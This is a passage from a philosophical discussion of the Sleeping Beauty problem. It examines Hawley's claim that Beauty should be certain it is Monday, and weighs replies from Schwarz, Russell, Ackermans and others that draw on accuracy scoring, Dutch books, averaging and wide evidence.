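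Suppose the coin lands heads. On the path you can see the mountains, so you are certain of heads. Arntzenius thinks that your credence should fall back to 1/2 once you are inside. You would have the same memories whichever way you had come, so the only relevant information you have left is that the coin was fair. You seem to have lost evidence even though nobody has altered your memory, just because the guardians would have altered it after tails. If that can happen, perhaps Beauty loses her evidence about what day it is on Monday morning because her memory might be erased that night.

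Hawley thinks that you should stay certain of heads. Conditionalization never lowers a credence of 1, and "the coin landed heads" doesn't stop being true. He also compares Arntzenius's reasoning to a familiar skeptical argument. If you think about vivid dreams, you may realize that you could have the same experiences while asleep, but you should not then ignore your evidence that you are awake. You have only learned something about a situation you are certain you are not in. Similarly, inside the gates you learn that you would have had the same memories after tails, but you arrived certain that the coin had landed heads.

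The first of these replies will not persuade Arntzenius, who presents Shangri-La as a problem for conditionalization. The comparison with dreaming is also imperfect, because a coin gave the sea route a known 50% chance. Schwarz argues that such chances matter. If a coin toss decided whether someone painted a wall red or shone a red light on it, you cannot be confident that it is painted red just because it looks red. But before you reached Shangri-La, you saw the mountains themselves and had no reason to doubt them. The disagreement is about whether that earlier evidence still counts.

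Hawley goes further in a footnote, arguing that even if you must have the same credence whenever you have the same evidence, it does not follow that this credence should be 1/2. You could be certain of heads inside the gates whichever way you came. You would be wrong if you had come by the sea, just as Beauty is wrong on Tuesday under the optimistic policy.

Hawley knew of no published defense of his verdict on Shangri-La, though he had heard that Schwarz defended it in a talk. In *I'm certain that I went by the Mountains* (2008), Schwarz uses the story to ask whether your beliefs have to fit your current evidence or whether earlier evidence can also count. His later *Shangri La Variations* adds an argument from accuracy. Suppose you are on the mountain path, about to pass through the gates, and can choose your credence once inside. You expect no surprising evidence and want to be as accurate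 as possible about the path you took. You should choose to stay confident that you came by the mountains, since you are already confident that you are on that path.

Weatherson (2015), in *Memory, Belief and Time*, defends retained beliefs in another way. He knows that the Chicago White Sox won the 2005 World Series, but does not remember the event or how he learned of it. Using a variant of Shangri-La, he argues that such a fact can be part of your evidence, so you do not always have to work out the past from how things seem now. On this view, two people in exactly the same present state can have different evidence, so a traveler who came by the mountains could keep evidence that a traveler who came by the sea lacks.

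These replies are enough for Hawley to answer the argument from loss, since they show how evidence could survive the mere threat of tampering. But they do not show that Beauty has evidence that it is Monday. At the gates, you already know that the coin landed heads and that the guardians will leave your memory alone, whereas Beauty does not know on Sunday night whether the researchers will tamper with hers.

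### Present evidence and earlier credence

Schwarz agrees with thirders that Beauty's evidence on Monday supports heads only to degree 1/3. Beauty remembers the plan, has no memories from after Sunday and knows that she is awake. That leaves three equally likely possibilities: heads and Monday, tails and Monday, and tails and Tuesday. Elga's two steps also give 1/3 if they are applied to what her evidence supports instead of what she should believe. Schwarz thinks her evidence supports heads to degree 1/2 given that it is Monday, and supports Monday and Tuesday equally given tails.

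But Schwarz denies that Beauty's credence must match this figure. Under conditionalization, what you should believe now depends on your earlier credences as well as your new evidence. If Beauty starts from her Sunday credence of 1/2, nothing she learns on waking is relevant to the coin. Waking counts against heads only if she sets that credence aside and judges by her present evidence alone. In *The Wednesday Sleeping Beauty Problem*, Schwarz concludes that 1/2 is the most plausible answer if earlier credences can constrain later ones, and that 1/3 follows if they cannot.

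Many philosophers think that your beliefs should fit your present evidence alone. Schwarz, in *Dynamic rationality*, finds this extremely implausible. If your evidence were only what you are sensing now, you would have to give up most of your beliefs about your surroundings whenever you closed your eyes. Philosophers who hold this view must therefore count more than current sensation as evidence, and Schwarz complains that they rarely explain what else they include.

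Schwarz (2025), in *Dynamic Rationality and Disproportionate Belief*, argues more generally that you should keep beliefs that your earlier evidence supported, even if your later evidence no longer supports them. Dropping them would predictably make your beliefs less accurate and expose you to simple Dutch books. It would also let you raise your confidence in something you want to be true by manipulating your evidence. For example, someone with a bad medical result could arrange to lose the evidence for it and then reasonably feel more hopeful, although her health would be no better.

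This gives Hawley a reason to keep premise (2) even if Beauty's present evidence supports heads only to 1/3. But Schwarz's distinction also threatens Hawley's argument, which needs both premises to conclude that Beauty should be certain it is Monday. If Schwarz is right, each premise is plausible on one reading, but they are not both true on either. If the premises are about what Beauty's evidence supports, then on Schwarz's account (1) is true and (2) is false, because her evidence supports heads to 1/2 given Monday but to 1/3 overall. If they are about her credence, (2) is true and (1) is false, because Schwarz thinks her credence in heads should be 1/2 overall and 2/3 given Monday.

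## Should Beauty be certain that it is Monday?

The two premises imply that Beauty should be certain that it is Monday, which is hard to believe. *Wilhelm and Lando on centred credence and chance* examines an argument by Wilhelm, who holds that it would be "obviously irrational" for Beauty to be certain of the day. Hawley admits that certainty seems wrong but argues that it is not.

### Can the story settle the question?

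One objection to Beauty being certain that it is Monday is that the story rules it out. Hawley points out that Michael Titelbaum's formal argument for 1/3 simply includes 0 < P(MON) < 1 among the facts of the case. Elga's original description doesn't include this assumption, which Hawley thinks people came to make later. He replies, as he does with Confused Cal, that a storyteller can decide what Beauty believes but not what she should believe.

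But a storyteller can also decide what evidence Beauty has, and that evidence affects what she should believe. In a passage Russell quotes, Lewis specifies that Beauty's "total evidence" on a Tuesday waking is exactly the same as on the Monday one. In *Too clever by halving*, Button, Rothschild and Spectre (2024) have her wake up "knowing only that it is either Monday or Tuesday".

Lewis's stipulation does not by itself refute Hawley. If the same evidence calls for the same credence, then Beauty should have the same credence that it is Monday on both days. Under the optimistic policy she does, because she is certain both times. An opponent has to add that her credence should not go beyond her present evidence, which Schwarz, for one, denies. Russell also notes that the stipulation makes sense only on some theories of evidence, because it requires Beauty to learn the same thing on Monday and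 on Tuesday when she notices that she is awake today.

The wording of Button and colleagues is harder for Hawley to answer. If Beauty knows only that it is Monday or Tuesday, it is difficult to see what could entitle her to be certain that it is Monday. But this may no longer be Hawley's case. In his version, nobody interferes with Beauty before Monday night, and she knew on Sunday that she would next wake on Monday. The dispute is over whether she therefore knows what day it is when she wakes, and a stipulation about a different case does not settle that.

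### Dreams and painted walls

Hawley thinks that people reject certainty because they are tempted to reason that Beauty cannot tell a Monday waking from a Tuesday one, so she has no evidence that it is Monday and should give Tuesday some credence. He replies that a skeptic could argue in the same way that you should give some credence to being asleep, a comparison to dreaming that he also uses for Shangri-La. Hawley does not say exactly where the skeptic goes wrong, but he thinks you can rationally be certain that you are awake. If so, reasoning of this form cannot be trusted in Beauty's case either.

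You might reply that you have overwhelming evidence that you are awake, while Beauty has none about what day it is. Hawley answers that Beauty has plenty of evidence, because she has many memories of Sunday, which she thinks of as yesterday. If she should distrust these memories because she would seem to have the same ones on Tuesday, then you should distrust your senses because you would seem to have the same experiences in a dream.

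Schwarz agrees that a Tuesday waking is a kind of skeptical scenario, but thinks you have to take such a scenario seriously when it has a known chance. His example is again the wall that looks red, where a coin toss decided whether it was painted red or lit by a red light. A Tuesday waking has a known chance too, since the coin gives Beauty a 50% chance of a second waking that feels just like the first. In Hawley's own wall example, the wall lit red is in a nearby room. But there you are already certain that you are not in that room, and Hawley needs to establish that Beauty is entitled to be certain that it is Monday.

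In the wall example, the coin decides which wall you are looking at now, whereas Beauty wakes on Monday however her coin lands, and it decides only whether she wakes again on Tuesday. If she could tell that it was Monday, the chance of a misleading waking on Tuesday would give her no reason to doubt it. So the wall example does not prove that she should be unsure, but it weakens the comparison with dreaming. If someone reliable told you that there was a 50% chance of your having a dream tonight that exactly duplicated this moment, it would be much less obvious that you should remain certain you are awake.

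### How accurate is certainty?

Hawley also suggests that being certain that it is Monday may be Beauty's best compromise. Because the drug resets her beliefs, she cannot be certain of the correct day on both Monday and Tuesday. The more accurate she is on Monday, the less accurate she will be if she wakes on Tuesday. If she is certain that it is Monday, she is sure to be right on Monday and will be wrong only if she wakes on Tuesday, which may not happen. Hawley concedes that attempts to make this argument precise are inconclusive, because different ways of scoring accuracy give different answers.

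The usual score is squared error, the square of the gap between your credence and the truth, where the truth counts as 1 if the proposition is true and 0 if it is false. Suppose Beauty has credence x in Monday whenever she wakes. Her error is (1 − x)² on Monday and x² on Tuesday. She is sure to wake on Monday and has a 50% chance of waking on Tuesday, so her expected total error is

(1 − x)² + x²/2.

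This is lowest at x = 2/3, which is the thirder's credence in Monday. Alternatively, we can average her error over the two wakings after tails, so that a run with two wakings counts no more than a run with one. The expected error is then

½(1 − x)² + ½ × [(1 − x)² + x²]/2 = ¾(1 − x)² + ¼x²,

which is lowest at x = 3/4, the credence of Lewisian halfers.

| Credence in Monday | Expected total error | Expected average error |
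|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | 0.375 | 0.250 |
| 2/3 | 0.333 | 0.194 |
| 3/4 | 0.344 | 0.188 |
| 1 | 0.500 | 0.250 |

Being certain that it is Monday leads to more total error than having no opinion about the day, and no less average error.

A linear score, which uses the gap itself instead of its square, does favor certainty. The expected total error is then 1 − x/2, which is lowest when x is 1, and the expected average error is lowest there too. But a linear score favors certainty about anything you think more likely than not. Your credence that a fair die will not land on six is 5/6, yet by this score you would expect to do best by being certain that it won't. Schwarz notes that most authors accept only scores by which you expect your own credences to be more accurate than any others. This requirement excludes the linear score and so removes its apparent support for Hawley.

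Brian Kierland and Bradley Monton used squared error to assess Beauty's credence in heads. They found that minimizing expected total error gives a credence of 1/3, while minimizing expected average error gives 1/2. Hawley's preprint cites them but swaps the two results.

### Schwarz's argument from accuracy

Schwarz (2025) also starts from accuracy, and his first step favors Hawley. On Sunday evening, Beauty wants to wake up with beliefs that are as accurate as possible. If she looks ahead only to Monday morning, she is certain that it will be Monday and has a credence of 1/2 in heads. She therefore expects to be most accurate if she wakes up with credences of 1/2 in HMON, 1/2 in TMON and 0 in TTUE. This is steadfast halfing, and Schwarz reaches it without using inertia or premise (1).

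The updating rule that Schwarz considers for beliefs about the time also implies that Beauty should be certain that it is Monday. Titelbaum thinks that such rules are too demanding. In a comment on Schwarz's blog post *Mike Titelbaum on Shifting and Sleeping Beauty*, he imagines being put in a sensory deprivation tank at noon. A rule that shifted his beliefs forward five minutes would require him to be certain at 12:05 that it was 12:05, even if he had no idea how quickly time was passing, which he calls crazy. However, Schwarz's rule shifts beliefs forward to the next moment when information arrives, and Beauty knows on Sunday when that will be, so she has less excuse than the man in the tank for losing track of the time.

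Schwarz gives up steadfast halfing because of the memory reset. He first considers a simpler case in which Beauty knows all along that the coin landed tails. If she is certain each time she wakes that it is Monday, her squared errors are 0 and 1. If she divides her credence equally between the two days, each squared error is 1/4, so the total is half as large. Schwarz concludes that when a single update fixes your beliefs on two occasions, both occasions should count equally in judging the update.

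In the actual experiment, the reset happens only after tails. Schwarz argues that Beauty still cannot ignore Tuesday and be certain that it is Monday just because the coin landed heads, since what is rational cannot depend on how an ordinary coin toss came out. If it could, she would also have to be certain of heads whenever the coin landed heads, because that would be the most accurate belief, even though she would be right only by luck.

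The Tuesday waking must therefore be given some weight. Schwarz gives half the weight to each outcome of the toss and divides the tails half equally between its two wakings, so HMON gets 1/2 and TMON and TTUE get 1/4 each. The most accurate credences match these weights. If each waking had full weight instead, the most accurate credences would be 1/3 each.

To argue for averaging, Schwarz describes Fred, who lives on a planet called Sunday. Tonight a machine will scan his body, destroy it, and rebuild it on a moon called Monday. If a fair coin lands tails, the machine will build another copy on a second moon, Tuesday. Adding up the accuracy of all the copies would raise Fred's credence in tails to 2/3 by the time he woke. Similarly, if you were undecided about a version of quantum mechanics in which people constantly split, you would become more and more confident in it without any relevant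 evidence. Schwarz finds this implausible.

Averaging leads to Lewisian halfing, because conditionalizing on Monday then raises Beauty's credence in heads to 2/3. Schwarz accepts this and rejects premise (1).

He also describes a version in which Beauty hears about the experiment only after she wakes. Until then she is confident that it is Monday. Then she learns that someone may have reset her memory last night. If she should be certain that it is Monday in the original story, this news should presumably not make her less confident. Schwarz thinks that it should, even if the coin landed heads and her memory is intact.

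### Ackermans on averaging

Ackermans objects that averaging gives different answers for different versions of the experiment, although the only difference is what Beauty will remember on Wednesday. In Lewis's version, the researchers erase her memory of Monday even after heads, so she wakes on Wednesday with Sunday evening as her last memory. Her Wednesday beliefs then also come directly from her Sunday ones, and averaging over Monday and Wednesday cuts the weight of HMON from 1/2 to 1/4. This is the same weight that TMON and TTUE each have. Beauty can tell when it is Wednesday, so on the other days she divides her credence equally among HMON, TMON and TTUE.

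| Version | When the researchers erase her memory | Credence in heads | Credence in Monday |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hawley, Schwarz | Monday night, only after tails | 1/2 | 3/4 |
| Lewis | Monday night, always | 1/3 | 2/3 |
| Elga | After every waking | 3/7 | 5/7 |

In a more extreme example, if the coin lands tails, Beauty wakes on a million days and forgets each waking, but on every day after Tuesday someone immediately tells her the date. Those extra days should hardly matter to what she believes on Monday. But they take up nearly all the weight for tails, so by averaging she should wake on Monday with a credence of about 0.999998 in heads.

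Ackermans avoids these results by averaging only over wakings that Beauty cannot tell apart, which restores 1/2 in every version. But if the goal is accuracy, Beauty should arguably also care about her beliefs later on Monday, after she hears what day it is. With squared error and equal weight for both stages, her best credence in heads on waking falls to about 0.42. Ackermans also doubts that Beauty should discount either tails waking. Judged on Sunday, each is as likely to happen as the heads waking, and giving all three wakings full weight leads to 1/3.

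Lewisian halfers have reason to worry about this, but it does not help Hawley. Beauty gives Tuesday some credence in all of these calculations, even with a million wakings. Certainty that it is Monday is best only if the Tuesday waking has no weight.

Hawley could say that Beauty's accuracy on Tuesday shouldn't affect what she believes on Monday, because her task on Monday is to believe what is true on Monday. Schwarz himself raises a difficulty of this kind. Suppose you will lose all your geographical knowledge tonight unless you become confident that the moon is made of cheese. It seems that you shouldn't become confident of this, however much your later accuracy would benefit. Doubting that it is Monday in order to be less wrong on Tuesday might be a mistake for the same reason. But the comparison works only if Beauty has good reason on Monday to think that it is Monday, as you have good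 reason to think that the moon is made of rock.

### Remembering that yesterday was Sunday

Russell describes what that reason could be. On an ordinary Monday, you know what day it is because you remember that yesterday was Sunday. Everything would seem the same to you if secret agents had drugged you so that you slept through a whole day, but they didn't. If evidence is wide, meaning that it includes the facts you observe and remember, then yours includes the fact that yesterday was Sunday, which entails that today is Monday.

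He illustrates this with Norma, a professor who teaches real students, and Skip, whose classroom is full of actors as part of a hoax. Their experiences are exactly alike. On the wide view, Norma's evidence shows that she has students, because she can see them. Skip has no such evidence, so she cannot rule out either real students or actors.

Beauty had an ordinary Sunday night. She heard about the experiment, slept and woke up, so on Monday she may well remember that yesterday was Sunday. If so, her evidence supports heads to degree 1/2, as Russell's reasoning about waking allows. On Tuesday she only seems to remember that yesterday was Sunday, so she cannot tell what day it is, and her evidence supports heads to degree 1/3. Russell notes that Schwarz's *Changing minds in a changing world* argues for the same difference between the days on other grounds. Under Hawley's optimistic policy,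 Beauty instead has the same credences on both days.

The two views are compatible with the same behavior by Beauty. If she follows her evidence on Monday and becomes certain that it is Monday, and the drug then resets her beliefs, she will wake on Tuesday with the same certainty. But on Russell's account, her evidence on Tuesday no longer supports that certainty, so the optimistic policy is right only on Monday.

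This gives Hawley the evidence for Monday that he lacked, but only if the threat of erasure does not destroy it. The threat cannot destroy it by lowering the probability of Monday, because once Beauty's evidence entails that it is Monday, learning more about the experiment cannot make Monday less than certain. Russell thinks that if memories count as evidence and credence should match evidence, the only remaining option is that Beauty does not really remember that yesterday was Sunday. Her apparent memory is true and was formed in the normal way, but knowing about the drug would have the same effect as erasing the memory and replacing it with a replica.

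Russell finds the idea of defeat natural, but he is not sure it is correct here and suspects the answer may depend on details of Beauty's psychology that the story omits. Appealing to wide evidence does not answer Schwarz either, because he denies that credence must match present evidence. Even if Beauty's evidence differs between the two days, the drug still gives her the same credences on both, so Schwarz's accuracy calculation is unchanged.

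### Betting that it is Monday

Someone who is certain that it is Monday should apparently bet on it at any odds. A member of Hawley's audience at a conference used this to construct a Dutch book. On Sunday, Beauty pays $15 for a bet that pays $30 if the coin lands tails. Each time she wakes, she pays $30 for a bet that pays $40 if it is Monday. After heads, she loses $15 on the coin and gains $10 on Monday, for a net loss of $5. After tails, she gains $15 on the coin and $10 on Monday but loses $30 on Tuesday, which is also a net loss of $5.

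Hawley replies that Beauty would refuse the waking bet, much as a halfer would refuse Hitchcock's. Accepting would gain her $10 today, but she is certain that after tails she would accept again tomorrow and lose $30. The expected value of accepting is therefore

½ × $10 + ½ × ($10 − $30) = −$5.

This is the right calculation in evidential decision theory, which considers both what your choice indicates and what it causes. Causal decision theory considers only what it causes. Hawley suggests that some causal decision theorists may agree with him, since what Beauty does on Monday has some influence on Tuesday. But for the calculation to be right in that theory, accepting the bet on Monday would have to cause her to accept it on Tuesday, and it does not. The drug erases the Monday waking and restores her Sunday state, and both choices result from that state. Her Monday and Tuesday selves are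 like the perfect twins in a betting example of Schwarz's, who face identical choices and reliably choose the same way, though neither twin's choice affects the other's.

Let q be Beauty's credence that she will accept on Tuesday if the coin lands tails. Her expected loss from Tuesday is ½ × $30 × q = $15q, whatever she does now. Accepting today is worth $10 − $15q and refusing is worth −$15q, so accepting is always $10 better. A steadfast halfer who follows causal decision theory will therefore take the bet and lose an expected $5 overall. This reasoning favors the waking bet only if her credence that it is Monday is above 3/4. A thirder would expect to lose $3.33 on the bet and would refuse it, and a Lewisian halfer would be indifferent.

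This need not mean that certainty is irrational. Schwarz has shown that, under idealized conditions, people who follow his rule for updating beliefs about the time are never open to a Dutch book of this kind. If Beauty could follow the rule the whole time, she would be certain of the correct day at both wakings, and she would refuse the bet on Tuesday. She loses because the drug prevents her from following the rule, and thirders, who are in the same position, lose on other bets. Still, Hawley's own reply is available only to someone who accepts evidential decision theory or finds some other way for Monday's choice to affect Tuesday's.

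### If she hears that it is Tuesday

A steadfast halfer has a further problem if someone tells her on Tuesday what day it is. She gave Tuesday zero credence, so conditionalization gives her no guidance. Button and colleagues describe a variant in which conditionalization gives her bad guidance.

Button and colleagues add a second coin. If the first coin lands tails, Beauty wakes on both days, and her memory is erased in between as usual. If it lands heads, she wakes only once, on Monday if the second coin lands heads and on Tuesday if it lands tails. On Sunday, her credence is 1/2 in tails on the first coin and 1/4 in each of the two heads outcomes. If she wakes and hears that it is Monday, she can rule out the heads outcome in which she wakes on Tuesday, so her credence in heads on the first coin should be (1/4)/(3/4) = 1/3. They argue that it should also be 1/3 if she hears that it is Tuesday.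 They conclude that, since she would answer 1/3 either way, she should answer 1/3 before she hears anything, and that halfers, who answer 1/2, are mistaken.

Hawley's premises suggest a reply to this argument. By inertia, Beauty keeps her Sunday credences about both coins when she first wakes, so she gives 1/4 to heads and Monday and 1/4 to heads and Tuesday. If her credence in heads given Monday is 1/3, she must give tails and Monday twice as much as heads and Monday, which is 1/2, leaving nothing for tails and Tuesday. She is unsure of the day but certain that she has not woken before. If she hears that it is Tuesday, she therefore becomes certain that the first coin landed heads. The argument fails because she would answer 1/3 only on hearing that it is Monday.

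But Beauty has a 1/2 chance of waking on Tuesday if the coin lands tails and only a 1/4 chance if it lands heads. If the researchers ran this experiment many times and always told her the day, a steadfast halfer would be certain of heads every time she woke on Tuesday, and she would be wrong in about two-thirds of those cases.
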